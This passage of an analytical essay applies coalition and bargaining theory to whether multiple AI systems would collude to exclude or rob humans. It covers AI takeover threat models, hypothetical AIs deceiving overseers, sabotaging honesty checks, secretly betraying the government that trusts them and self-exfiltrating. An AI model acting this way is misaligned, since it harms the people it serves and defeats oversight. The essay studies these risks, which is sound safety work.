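One reply to Dai's essay was that the hard part of cooperation is often deciding how to split the gains. Dai thought enforcing the agreement was usually harder. Suppose a strong country has a 90% chance of conquering a weak one in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. Both would save money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with the weak country surrendering on nine of the ten numbers. But if the strong country lost the roll, it could go to war anyway, which would raise the weak country's total risk of conquest to 99%.

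Two countries that both know the odds, and that could hand their armies to a trusted successor, could roll the die and keep to the result. With three parties, however, some pair could still do better under a different division, even if all three knew one another's strength exactly and kept every promise. Greater intelligence would not change this, although intelligent systems might find it easier to settle on a convention, such as an even split between allies.

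The terms of a merger might also need to change over time. Andrew Critch has argued that agents with different beliefs would bet their future influence over a merged system, so that more weight goes to whichever agent predicts better. Each party could agree because it expects to win. An overconfident system could agree to a merger that looked equal and end up with very little influence.

### Talking faster than humans can

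Ruthenis finds mutual inspection and joint successors plausible but thinks the argument doesn't need them, because powerful parties can exclude a weaker one just by talking to each other more often. Ruthenis imagines a tribe that tries to play two colonising nations off against each other and makes one of them a sensible offer. The two nations meet many times before the tribe's next meeting with that nation. They work out what the tribe is planning, use its offer as a bargaining chip, and eventually reach a deal the tribe can't match.

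Baron and Ferejohn's model of legislative bargaining lets us test part of this argument. In each round, a randomly chosen party proposes a division, which takes effect if a majority accepts it. Otherwise, the process repeats. Suppose X, Y and H have one vote each, and all three value a unit received one round later at 90% of a unit now. If H makes one proposal in ten, it still gets a third of the spoils on average. If it makes one in a hundred, it gets about 5%, and if it never makes any, it gets nothing.

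H's share holds up at first because a party that rarely makes proposals will accept less, so the others choose it as a partner more often. When H makes only one proposal in a hundred, X and Y always choose it, but they give it less than 5 units. In this model, then, making fewer proposals hurts H badly only if the gap in proposal rates is very large. The gap might well be that large between humans and systems that think much faster, and humans might not even be able to answer an offer in time.

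Humans might also be unable to tell a real deal from a fake one. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, GideonF suggested that one AI system might help humans defeat two others in return for 80% of all future resources, since an equal split among the three systems would give it only a third. Ruthenis replied that humans couldn't verify or enforce such a deal, so the system would betray them once they were no longer useful. It could also sabotage any tools it gave them for checking its honesty. Finnveden doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much, but agreed that cooperation among the AI systems was "not a slam dunk".

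Ruthenis's objection explains why the humans might lose their remaining 20%, but it gives the AI system no reason to refuse the alliance. The alliance would be even more attractive if the system expected to keep everything. An AI system could therefore break up an all-AI coalition by allying with humans, even if the humans gained nothing in the end.

### Humans as the obvious outsiders

Hanson doubts that AI systems would form a single bloc. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he expects many competing suppliers to sell AI systems that do specialised jobs. He thinks competition among these systems would limit the harm any one of them could do, as competition among armies and employers does now. Companies and armies already guard against coups by their own managers and officers, and Hanson sees no reason to fear a coup by AI systems more than one by people.

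Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed. He thinks even AI systems no better at cooperating than humans would probably stage a coup together once they were likely to succeed. In his view, because AI systems would differ systematically from humans, an alliance of all of them against humans would be a *focal point*, an arrangement that people expect because it stands out. A focal point doesn't change what any coalition can win, but it can help the parties settle on one coalition when the core is empty.

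Kokotajlo compared AI systems leaving humans out to humans ganging up on horses. Hanson answered that horses didn't build humans or bring them into a horse society where each human served a particular horse. An AI system that works for one company might deal with that company's staff every day and never meet a rival's system. The company would also have good reason to make its system transparent to itself, but little reason to do so for a rival's system.

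Kokotajlo replied with a story about an island where the law forbids people to learn foreign languages or understand foreign technology. The islanders bring in European workers until, by 1800, the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. He finds it very implausible that the islanders would still be in control. That seems right, but the story does little to explain how Europeans from rival countries would divide the island, which is the harder question for an alliance of AI systems.

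He also accepts that a mixed coalition might form first, with humans and most of the AI systems allied against one system. But he asks "who gets voted off the island next", another AI system or the humans. AI systems would gain power much faster than humans, so their human allies would eventually become a burden. In the strong case, this would take little growth. A, B and C have 12 units of power against 12.5 for D and H. If all four AI systems became 25% more powerful and H did not, each side would have 15, and any further growth in the AI systems' power would make H a null player.

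This reply concedes that some AI systems might lose out before humans do. It also gives the remaining systems no reason to stop once the humans are gone, since they can ask the same question about one another. Kokotajlo mentions that the AI systems might avoid this problem if they all had similar goals, because they were copies of one model or had similar training. They would then have little to divide, and coalition theory would hardly apply.

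### Why would the exclusions stop at humans?

Ruthenis argues that AI systems would not help humans join their agreement because every extra signatory leaves less for the others. This is Riker's reasoning, and it also gives AI systems a reason to exclude each other. Suppose Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences have equal power and share 100 units equally with humanity as a twenty-first party, so that each gets about 4.8 units. Excluding humans raises each share to 5. Also excluding nine of the AI systems raises it to 9.1, and the remaining eleven are still a majority. A system that wants to avoid diluting its share therefore gains far more by excluding other AI systems than by excluding humans.

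More systems would share the resources if they couldn't make binding promises. Under the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, a group of twenty nearly equal systems would shrink to fifteen. But the view that AI systems would share among themselves usually assumes they can make binding promises, which would make a coalition of eleven safe.

Ruthenis offers another argument that could help explain a wider agreement. Superintelligent systems might converge on the same methods of reasoning, so each could expect the others to honour a bargain if it did so itself, even without communicating. Humans don't share these methods, so the bargain would leave them out. If the twenty systems were equal and reasoned alike, each would expect the same chance of joining a narrow majority of eleven. An 11-in-20 chance of 9.1 units averages 5 units, the same as an equal share, so systems even slightly averse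 to risk would prefer to include all twenty.

This symmetry disappears when some systems are stronger than others, and an agreement to ignore humans could be very bad for the weaker ones. Suppose all four AI systems in the strong case refuse to deal with H, which keeps its 2.5 units of power. A, B and C have 12 units between them and need more than 12.25 to win, so they need D, but D can still win with any one of them. This makes D a veto player, and the only division in the core gives it all 100 units.

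A, B and C therefore have good reason to keep talking to the humans. Disarming H would also free them from D's veto, but they would need D's help, and D has strong reason to refuse.

### Would other AI systems see a thief?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI system could rob humans without losing the trust of other AI systems. We don't call a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn, and AI systems could likewise respect one another's property without respecting ours. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI systems would prefer this to an arrangement in which humans, who could put up little resistance, owned most of the Earth.

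Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the major decisions. They expect the city's humans to end up with nearly all the real power, even though nobody could predict exactly how. In coalition terms, owning something on paper doesn't make a party pivotal. The comparison assumes that humans have as little power over AI systems as mice have over us, so it fits a case where humans are weak better than one where they are strong.

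The hen example works only if every AI system is confident that it won't be treated like a hen. Guive Assadi questioned whether they would be in episode 48 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026). He imagined weak, medium and strong AI systems, where the weak ones see humans lose everything and fear that they will be next. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that the systems could draw an obvious line between those that do useful work and those that don't. Assadi replied that the weak systems would probably become useless one day too, while still owning the property they had saved.

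Yudkowsky and Soares have a possible answer, which is that a system able to inspect another's mind could check directly whether the other planned to take its resources, rather than judging by how the other had treated humans. But a weak system would have to be good enough at inspection to do this, and it would also need some protection in case the other system's plans later changed.

### Minds that are opaque even to themselves

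In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AI systems may not be able to inspect one another well enough to reach agreement. Neural networks are "opaque even to themselves" and resemble brains more than software with provable behaviour. Even rational parties can fail to agree if they can't reveal their strength without giving away an advantage, or if they can't commit to keeping an agreement. Sharing their networks' weights would help with both problems only if the other party could interpret them.

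A joint successor would raise similar problems, since one of its builders might hide a weakness or a back door in it. Less capable parties might also be unable to inspect the design properly. This would exclude humans from the deal, but it could also exclude weak AI systems. Only the parties that could check the successor would remain, and those might be just the two or three most capable systems.

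Assadi goes further in the AXRP interview and says he doesn't see the point of merging. The only existing technique he mentions is averaging the numbers in two neural networks of the same size, and he doubts anyone has a use for it. This is a weaker objection, because Dai proposes building a new system with combined goals, which doesn't require blending two networks. Assadi does see a clear use for simulating a possible business partner in a thousand situations to see whether it would cheat.

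Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to overcome such difficulties, if necessary by redesigning themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. This is more plausible for superintelligences than for systems only somewhat more capable than people. If the less capable systems could seize resources before they could verify one another's promises, they would have to divide them without this assurance. They might also find promises harder to enforce than humans do, because a program that can copy itself elsewhere is difficult to punish.

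### When an AI system bargains for humans

Humans who can't check an agreement themselves might have an AI system that can. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a fictional scenario in which a trustworthy American system, Elara-3, negotiates with two systems hostile to humans. The three agree to leave Earth to Elara-3 and divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2, which runs in China, gets 50%, its ally Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 keeps 25% for the United States and its allies.

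The two hostile systems get three quarters of space even though they would probably lose an all-out war. They can threaten enormous destruction, and Elara-3, like the people it represents, would accept a smaller share rather than risk losing everything. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government. Each party's share depends on what it could do if the talks failed, and humans get a share because a powerful system works for them.

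To enforce the deal, the three systems design a fourth, Consensus-1, which has to run on most of the world's AI chips. Making suitable chips takes nearly a year, and for the first few months governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Even after Consensus-1 is running, its designers aren't completely sure that it will carry out their agreement. Kokotajlo commented that the scenario's sequence of events was a bit too fast and too optimistic.

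Ruthenis would object that humans who knew how to build an AI system they could trust wouldn't need to play hostile ones off against each other. That is true if every developer has this knowledge, but in the scenario one company succeeds where others fail. Keeping such a system under human control may also have a drawback. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai points out that a system that lets humans shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. Consensus-1 avoids this problem because the three systems remain separate and have it enforce fixed shares.

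A powerful AI system doesn't help people if it is secretly working for itself. China's leaders trust Deep-2 throughout the negotiations, and Deep-2 keeps the division of space secret from them. They learn too late that it has betrayed them, and they lose power while Deep-2 keeps its half of the universe.

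## The view that property rights or alliances would keep humans in

Humans might keep a share of resources even if no powerful AI system works for them. One argument is that AI systems would leave human property alone because taking it would put their own property at risk. This could protect even humans who are too weak to affect which coalition wins. Another is that some coalition of AI systems would want humans on its side, which helps only humans who have something to offer. The two arguments depend on different facts, so one could be wrong even if the other is right.

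### Law instead of shared values

In 2009, about two dozen experts met at a workshop after the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, and mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson replied in *Prefer Law to Values* that a shared law matters more. He asked readers to imagine choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they would care much more about finding people they like, low prices and safety from theft and violence than about what the locals value.

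Hanson thinks humans will be in the same position once robots are vastly more capable than we are. He hopes we could then live on our savings, but that depends on robots using the same law with us as they use with each other, which is the condition Dai attacked.

Many readers asked why the robots wouldn't exterminate us. Hanson answered the next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, by quoting an essay he wrote in 1994. He argued that short people could revolt tonight and kill all the tall people, but they know blond people might be next, and nobody can tell where the killing would end.

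He added that organising such an attack is expensive, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. The first attack also makes later ones easier to organise, so everyone has more to fear. Victims with friends and business partners throughout society would hear about the plan early and could "suggest other groups to eat instead". They would then be recontracting, because they expect to lose and are looking for a different majority with a different victim.

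*Might law save us from uncaring AI* develops Hanson's idea as a problem about coalitions. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants, and constant conflict leaves the group as a whole worse off. Law is a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim when some members try to dominate others. Anyone who wants to overturn it must recruit a majority in secret, and each recruit has a reason to report the plot. If each recruit has a 99% chance of keeping quiet, a plot that needs 3 recruits has a 97% chance of staying secret, but one that needs 100 has only a 37% chance. Law would therefore protect humans better among many powerful AI systems than among three or four.

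Human kindness might explain why majorities rarely rob minorities, in which case the pattern might not carry over to AI systems. To test this explanation, the essay considers people most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. They seem to fare much better than they would without law, but this is only the writer's impression.

### Why the other states don't rob Alaska

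Assadi makes the most detailed version of the argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He asks why the other 49 US states don't take everything in Alaska, where property is worth roughly $1 trillion excluding federal holdings. Taking it would be illegal, but 49 states are enough to amend the Constitution, and Alaska couldn't win a civil war. Other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the states hold back mainly because everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing.

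The example is persuasive partly because the gain is small. Dividing $1 trillion among roughly 340 million other Americans would give each about $3,000, and even a modest lasting fall in income would soon cancel that out. Humans who still owned most of the world's wealth would be a much more tempting target.

The Bolshevik nationalisations are Assadi's main evidence of how large the losses can be. He says in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, so the confiscations can't explain the whole collapse.

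The Bolsheviks took farms and factories from people who were running them, but in Assadi's scenario, as Filan pointed out, humans may do no useful work and live on rents and dividends. Robbing them would not directly stop any production, so all the damage would have to come from AI systems' fear for their own property.

### What it costs to reopen the division

As long as everyone accepts existing ownership, the parties don't have to negotiate over who gets what. Robbing one group could reopen that question for everybody, and because the core is empty, no AI system could then be sure of keeping what it had.

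But instability alone is not enough to deter AI systems from taking humans' resources. Suppose three equally powerful AI systems own 30 units each, and humans own the other 10. If the systems redivide all 100 units, two of them will end up with 50 each and the third with nothing. Each system has a two-in-three chance of being a winner, so it can expect 33⅓ units on average, more than the 30 it has now. The systems would keep the current division only if they disliked risk or expected a struggle to destroy some of the resources.

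We can work out how much destruction it would take. Let h be the number of units, out of 100, that humans own. Let p be the probability that robbing them starts a struggle among the AI systems, and c the fraction of everything that the struggle would destroy. As a group, the systems gain h units from the robbery and lose 100pc units on average. If they are equally likely to win and care only about averages, they do better to leave humans alone when

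100pc > h.

If humans own 10 units and a struggle would destroy half of everything, p has to exceed 20% to deter the AI systems. If humans own only 1 unit, 2% is enough. If they own 80, even a certain struggle would not deter the systems, because it would destroy only 50. Humans would therefore be safest when they owned a small part of a very rich economy and least safe while they still owned most of it. AI systems would probably have less power at that earlier stage, which might protect humans for a time.

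The calculation also assumes that no system knows who would win. In the weak case of the five-party example, A, B and C can expect to win and then stay together, because none of them can safely expel another. If the human faction H owns 10 units and each of the four AI systems owns 22.5, then A, B and C together own 67.5 and could take all 100. They would gain from a struggle unless it destroyed nearly a third of the total. So humans are better off when the AI systems can't predict which coalition would form.

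### Would every AI system fear being next?

In his interview, Assadi distinguished between weak, medium and strong AI systems. When Filan raised the idea of robbing only the unproductive, Assadi answered that the weak systems too would one day be obsolete and need the same protection as humans.

Whether this worries a grade A system depends on how much it cares about the future. Suppose it gains 1 unit by robbing humans now but, because of the precedent, loses 10 units of savings when it becomes obsolete. If it values a unit in each year at 95% of a unit the year before, the loss outweighs the gain as long as obsolescence is less than about 45 years away. AI systems have so far become obsolete much sooner than that.

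A system that never expected to become obsolete would not have this worry, which could undermine the other systems' restraint. Suppose all the systems know that grade C is the last. Grade C would then rob grade B once B was obsolete, no matter how B had treated others, so B would gain no protection by sparing grade A, and A would gain none by sparing humans. Assadi's answer therefore works best if nobody can tell when progress will end.

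Filan suggested that AI designs might eventually reach a physical limit. Assadi thinks this is far off, and that even then, changes in fashion or in how companies work could make a system obsolete. He also suggests that AI systems might want to retire, though he doesn't rely on this.

His answer for systems that will never be replaced is that weaker systems could go on strike. Filan imagined that the best AI systems make up 60% of the workforce and weaker ones the other 40%. If the best systems robbed humans, the weaker ones might refuse to work for the same wages. Filan said the best systems could respond by killing the weaker ones and running copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi countered that the weaker systems could destroy those computers first, and that small, cheap systems might always be the best choice for simple, repetitive work. If so, the winners would have to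 build replacements for the systems they had killed.

This answer relies on bargaining power instead of property rights. Weaker AI systems would be safe because the stronger ones needed their work or feared sabotage. That would protect humans only if the weaker systems saw the robbery of humans as a warning about their own future and were willing to strike over it.

Even if robbing humans were a bad idea for every AI system, one of them might do it anyway. Filan supposed that each system has a 0.5% chance of trying. With 100 independent systems, the chance that at least one tries is 39%, and once one has tried, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi replied that AI systems might police one another to protect property in general. For this to work, a winning coalition would have to return what the thief had taken to the humans, even though its members could keep it.

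### Other rules about who can own property

Assadi accepts that AI systems could give up the present system of property if another rule became the focal point instead. He considers three such rules, each of which would remove in a different way an AI system's fear that its own resources would be taken next.

Under the first, a single superintelligent system owns everything. A system stronger than all the others together could not be threatened by them, so p is zero. Assadi thinks this would probably require a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, this happens if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. Assadi judged that recent progress had perhaps an even chance of meeting this condition, although he called the data extremely noisy. He put the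 chance of an explosion at only 5–10%, because the supply of computing hardware would be fixed during one and AI systems would have to produce their own training data.

The second rule would give property only to systems with superhuman skill at coordination. If those systems could reliably commit to a new division, they could rob humans without starting a struggle. Assadi agrees that parties with no coordination problems would not need property rights. His main reply is that AI systems can't inspect one another well enough to solve all these problems.

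The systems might not need perfect coordination, though, if they coordinated so much better than humans that dealing with us was pointless. Humans don't trade with ants, but Assadi follows Katja Grace in arguing that we would hire ants to clean pipes if we could explain the offer, and AI systems can talk to us. He adds that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though the man doesn't understand its contracts or software. But a government stronger than Amazon protects the ice cream seller, so we can't infer from his safety whether the strongest parties would respect a weak one's property if nobody could force them to.

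Filan also pointed out that many animals seem to understand the wish not to be killed, and we kill them anyway. If powerful agents spared the weak to set a good example, humans would already be sparing pigs in case AI systems came to treat us as we treat them. Assadi answered that animals don't follow such a rule themselves, and that most people have never thought about how AI systems might judge their behaviour, whereas AI systems would know that more capable ones were coming.

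Under the third rule, all AI systems can own property and humans can't. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* identifies a clear dividing line like this as one of the main dangers to Hanson's argument. If everyone can see what separates the victims from the rest, robbing them looks like a special case and is little evidence of who might be next. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on such a line when they compare humans to hens.

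Assadi replies that most obvious divisions between groups never lead to war, and that coalitions could include both humans and AI systems. He thinks denying rights to AI systems would make the division more dangerous. Slave revolts have sometimes led to indiscriminate killing, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the deaths of all the French. If AI systems could own property too, the law would no longer separate them from humans. A wide variety of AI systems, including some that were part human, would make the division even less clear.

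Even with equal legal rights, some visible differences between humans and AI systems would remain. Once human labour was obsolete, the division between them would be nearly the same as Filan's division between those who produce nothing and those who do useful work. An AI system that expected to stay useful for a long time could feel safe whether resources were taken from humans or from everyone who produced nothing.

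### Evidence from conquests

Assadi argues that stronger societies have rarely taken everything from weaker ones. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, which made Mexico easier to govern. According to a story Assadi tells, the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the land into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the population instead.

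The conquerors in Mexico and China held back because the people they spared were useful as rulers or taxpayers, not to protect property in general. These cases therefore give little reason to expect that humans who own things but produce nothing would be spared.

The case of the Cherokees is closer to Assadi's argument. Thomas Jefferson's government encouraged them to take up modern farming, which needed much less land. The United States could then acquire most of the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Many Cherokees changed how they farmed, but Andrew Jackson's government later broke its agreements and forced them out. Assadi considers this irrational even from a selfish point of view, because peoples further west learned not to trust the United States and fought harder.

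Even if Assadi is right about the cost, it did not deter Jackson or the settlers who had already moved onto Cherokee land. Assadi blames racism and weak policing, and AI systems might have neither problem. But he also regards Jefferson's policy, which would have taken most of the Cherokees' land, as economically rational. Concern for property might therefore stop AI systems from taking everything but still let them take a great deal.

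Tasmania is the clearest example Assadi knows of where total expropriation benefited those who carried it out. The technological gap was enormous, and the British settlers and the Tasmanians had no shared legal system and no way to negotiate a treaty. He expects AI systems to develop inside the human economy, so they would already share a system of property with humans by the time the gap became that large. His personal judgement is that the risk of human extinction or enslavement is roughly 5–10% if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Most of the remaining risk comes from a single system, or a tightly coordinated group, pulling far ahead of everyone else.

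Secure property would also protect people only in proportion to what they own. Assadi expects humans to own land and shares in companies, but not the AI systems themselves. Someone with no savings who had lost their job to an AI system would have to rely on tax-funded support or other people's generosity.

### When humans still have something to sell

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein also want to give AI systems economic rights, but for a different reason. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that humans and an AI system with conflicting goals would by default face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both attack than if neither does. The made-up payoffs below have this structure, with the humans' payoff first.

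| | AI system leaves humans alone | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave the AI system alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system is peaceful, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by leaving it alone. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking too and 0 otherwise. The AI system faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades, which an attack would end. Suppose peaceful trade is worth an extra g to each side. Peace then gives each side 3 + g, so if g is more than 2, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But trade makes peace stable only if both sides expect peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting.

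*The case for AI property rights* points out that this proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour, for example to maintain data centres. If machines could do the same work more cheaply, g would shrink and the dilemma would return. Assadi's own argument doesn't require humans to work at all, but it does require several AI systems that fear one another. Salib and Goldstein's argument could work with only one AI system.

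Assadi also thinks economic rights would encourage companies to make AI systems safer. If AI systems could keep their wages, companies would profit only from systems that willingly paid back the cost of training them. Filan objected that a company that could make its systems willing to do this could make them do whatever it wanted, so human safety would hardly depend on property rights. Assadi expects the first systems to be easy to align but thinks that values could drift over many generations, and that property rights would matter more as this happened.

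### Humans as one more possible ally

The second main argument is that AI systems with different goals are also rivals of each other. A system whose goal is to make paperclips may have no more reason to ally with one whose goal is to make staples than with a human government. If two AI systems and the humans are competing, and any two of the three can win together, either AI system could ally with the humans just as well as with the other AI system.

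While humans are still in charge, they might even be better partners than other AI systems. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson asked why AI systems would collude with each other "rather than with some human group". One AI system that sided with humans could report all the others. Suppose twenty systems are planning a takeover, and each has an independent 5% chance of informing on the rest. Each system would then face only a 38% chance that the other nineteen all keep quiet. The plotters' odds would be much better if they were copies of one model or had similar training, since they might all make the same choice.

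The reward an informer would want depends on how much it values extra resources. Suppose three AI systems have a 60% chance of taking over, and would share 100 units equally if they succeeded and get nothing if they failed. The table shows the smallest certain reward that would leave one of them as well off as it would be taking part.

| How the system values resources | Smallest reward |
|---|---|
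| Every unit adds equally to its satisfaction | 20 units |
| Its satisfaction grows with the square root of its share | 12 units |
| It wants 1 unit and has no use for more | 0.6 units |

Davidson made the same general point, that humans needn't offer a large share to a system that values each extra unit less. Finnveden, who favours offering such deals, was more worried about systems that want a lot of resources. He put the chance that humans would credibly offer these systems a large share of everything at less than 50%, even if that would prevent a takeover, because he expected humans to neglect many useful precautions.

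They also disagreed about whose promises would be more believable. Davidson thought humans had an advantage because they could use legal institutions they were committed to upholding. An AI system planning to break the law and deceive humans, he thought, would give its fellow plotters little reason to trust it. He compared this to revolutions in which the victors turn on one another. Finnveden replied that the AI systems wouldn't need to rely on promises if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. For example, each might control something the others would still need, which would give it a lasting veto.

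Humans would also have to know which AI system to believe. Finnveden expected that capable enough systems could make arguments too complicated for humans to judge, both about who was plotting and about which safety proposals would leave humans in charge. Davidson thought some evidence would be easy to understand, such as proof that a system had tried to copy itself off the company's computers. He acknowledged that a careful plotter would try to avoid leaving such evidence, but this would restrict the plans it could use.

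The argument is most plausible before a takeover, while humans still control courts, money and computing hardware. Afterwards, humans might be a null player, like H in the weak case. An alliance would then depend on humans still having something to contribute or threaten.

### Which humans would the alliance include?

Davidson noted that a few people could make an offer without waiting for all of humanity to agree. Finnveden answered that a small group would struggle to grant an AI system legal rights that nobody could take away, or real power to defend its share. He thought this would probably require a government's support, though a system that was easy to satisfy might accept a large amount of bitcoin.

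A government or company that made such a deal might bargain only for itself. In the strong case, D and H can win together, and if they share in proportion to their power, H gets 20 of the 100 units. But H would have helped an AI system take those 100 units from humans in general, and people outside the faction would get nothing.

The Spanish conquest of Mexico followed a similar pattern. The Tlaxcalans fought alongside the Spanish against the Aztecs, and according to AXRP, Tlaxcala was among the cities that kept some of their lands. Its alliance did not protect the other peoples the Spanish conquered.

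Such an alliance could also undermine the argument from property. A faction that helped rob other humans would show that owners who can't defend themselves may lose everything. If its AI partner later stopped needing its help, the faction would have to rely on the property rights it had helped to violate.

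## Do majority divisions keep changing? Experiments with people and AI agents

The views described so far imply different outcomes when any division can lose to a rival majority. If recontracting never stops, the winners should keep changing. Riker's principle implies that each winning coalition will be small, whether or not it lasts. Parties that adopt a convention, such as an even split between allies, might keep the same deal for a long time. Economists have tested these expectations by paying people to divide money by majority vote, and researchers have recently begun to study coalitions of language models.

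### One agreement ends the game

Most of the experiments with people build on Baron and Ferejohn's 1989 model, in which a randomly chosen party proposes a division and the game ends if a majority accepts it. If the proposal fails, a proposer is again chosen at random, and each unit is worth only a fraction δ of what it was worth in the previous round.

Suppose that X, Y and Z divide 100 units and that delay costs them almost nothing, so δ is close to 1. We can find the predicted division in three steps:

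1. The parties are alike, so before chance picks a proposer, each can expect 33⅓ units on average.
2. If a proposal fails, the parties are back where they started. A party that votes no can therefore expect 33⅓ units, and it will vote for any proposal that gives it at least that much.
3. The proposer needs only one other vote. It offers 33⅓ units to one party, offers the other nothing, and keeps 66⅔.

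The proposer therefore gets two thirds, its partner one third, and the remaining party nothing. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of this research, gives the general formula. If n members divide a prize and q votes are enough, each of the proposer's q − 1 partners gets δ/n of the prize, and the proposer keeps 1 − (q − 1)δ/n. With five patient members and simple majority rule, the proposer keeps 60 units and two partners get 20 each.

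The parties agree in the first round even though the core is empty. The excluded party would outbid the proposer, but the game ends before it can. In this model, an empty core means that nobody knows in advance who will win, but the result doesn't change afterwards.

The prediction also assumes that parties ignore the past. If they can reward or punish one another for earlier votes, any division can be an equilibrium, provided there are enough parties and they are patient enough.

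The model also gives average shares for the five-party example, in which A, B, C and D have power 3, 4, 5 and 10, and the human faction H has 1 in the weak case or 2.5 in the strong case. These averages assume that each party is equally likely to propose and that delay does not reduce payoffs.

| Party | Average share, weak case | Average share, strong case |
|---|---|---|
| D | 36 | 43 |
| A, B and C | 18 each | 14 each |
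| H | 9 | 14 |

In the weak case, H's 9 units come entirely from its right to make proposals. Nobody needs H's vote, but in one round out of five H can offer A, B and C about 18 units each and keep the other 45. AI systems that divided resources by force would have no reason to give a null player this right, and without it H would get nothing. In the strong case, H depends less on being given this right, because the others sometimes need its vote.

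### Small coalitions and generous proposers

Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Steven Lehrer ran the first laboratory test of the full model in 2003, with groups of five. Under the standard rule, groups agreed without delay, and the most common coalition was the smallest possible majority. Proposers got more than anyone else but much less than the theory predicts, even after playing the game many times.

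When a randomly chosen member could amend a proposal before the vote, groups took considerably longer to agree and often formed larger coalitions than necessary. The theory allows for both effects, because an amendment gives an excluded member a chance to outbid the proposer. Bargaining among AI systems that could keep making counteroffers would be closer to this version of the game.

Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg ran experiments comparing majority rule with unanimity. Groups of three that decided by majority mostly formed pairs, and they agreed faster than groups that needed everyone's consent. Under majority rule, groups of seven had more delays than groups of three. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* attributes these delays partly to proposers in the larger groups, who demanded more relative to an equal share.

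People also seem to understand that they should accept an offer at least as good as what they could expect by waiting. Fréchette and Emanuel Vespa varied the cost of delay, which changes how much a member can expect after voting no, and about 90% of votes matched this rule.

An experiment by Fréchette, Kagel and Massimo Morelli has the same structure as the strong case. One member had three times as many votes as each of the other four, so it could win with any one of them, and the four could win without it. By the calculation above, a proposer in D's position should keep about 86 of 100 units and give its partner 14. But when the strong member proposed in the experiment, its share was comparable to its partners'. If AI systems behaved this way, a faction like H would do far better than the theory predicts.

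Fréchette and colleagues also separately varied members' votes and their chances of proposing. Baron and Ferejohn's model fitted the results better than Gamson's law of proportional sharing. This weakens the case for Riker's stricter principle, which relies on proportional sharing to explain why D would prefer H to A as a partner.

### What happens when members can talk

Letting members talk brings the results closer to the theory. Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman let members of five-person groups send messages before each proposal, either to everyone or to chosen members. Delays almost disappeared, the vast majority of agreements included only the three members needed to win, and proposers kept significantly more.

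The messages show why. The other members privately told the proposer how little they would accept, and the proposer chose those who asked for the least, so the conversation worked like an auction for places in the coalition. Kagel and Andrzej Baranski found the same pattern in groups of three.

When Agranov and Tergiman required unanimity instead, most messages were public and concerned fairness and equality, and the divisions became more equal. The voting rule therefore determines whether talking helps the weak. AI systems could easily run this kind of auction because they could exchange private offers very quickly. A human faction that could not follow the bidding might lose its place in the majority even if its support was as useful as anyone else's.

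### When today's division is tomorrow's default

A single final vote suits a prize that the winners can use up. But farmland and data centres produce something new every year, so a majority could redirect each year's output. In the repeated version of the game, the parties divide a new 100 units in every round. A randomly chosen party proposes a division, and the parties vote between it and the division from the previous round. The winning division becomes the default in the next round.

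Kalandrakis (2001), in *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games*, worked out an equilibrium for three parties that care only about their own shares. In this equilibrium, before long, whoever makes the proposal takes everything.

To see why, suppose the default is (60, 40, 0). If chance picks X, it proposes (100, 0, 0). Z gets nothing either way, so it has no immediate reason to object, and Kalandrakis assumes that an indifferent party votes yes. If chance picks Y, it can take everything in the same way. If chance picks Z, it needs the vote of a party that already has something, so it matches Y's smaller share and proposes (0, 40, 60). Each round therefore has a two-thirds chance of ending with one party taking all 100 units.

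Once one party has everything, any proposer can take the next 100 units with the vote of a party that would get nothing anyway. Z even has a reason to want such a default. When its turn came to propose, it could keep all 100 units under a default of (100, 0, 0), but only 60 under (60, 40, 0).

On average, the parties need at most two and a half rounds to reach this pattern. After that, the whole prize moves to a different party in two out of three rounds, on average. Kalandrakis points out that this is much more orderly than the endless wandering some people infer from McKelvey's theorems, because only three divisions occur.

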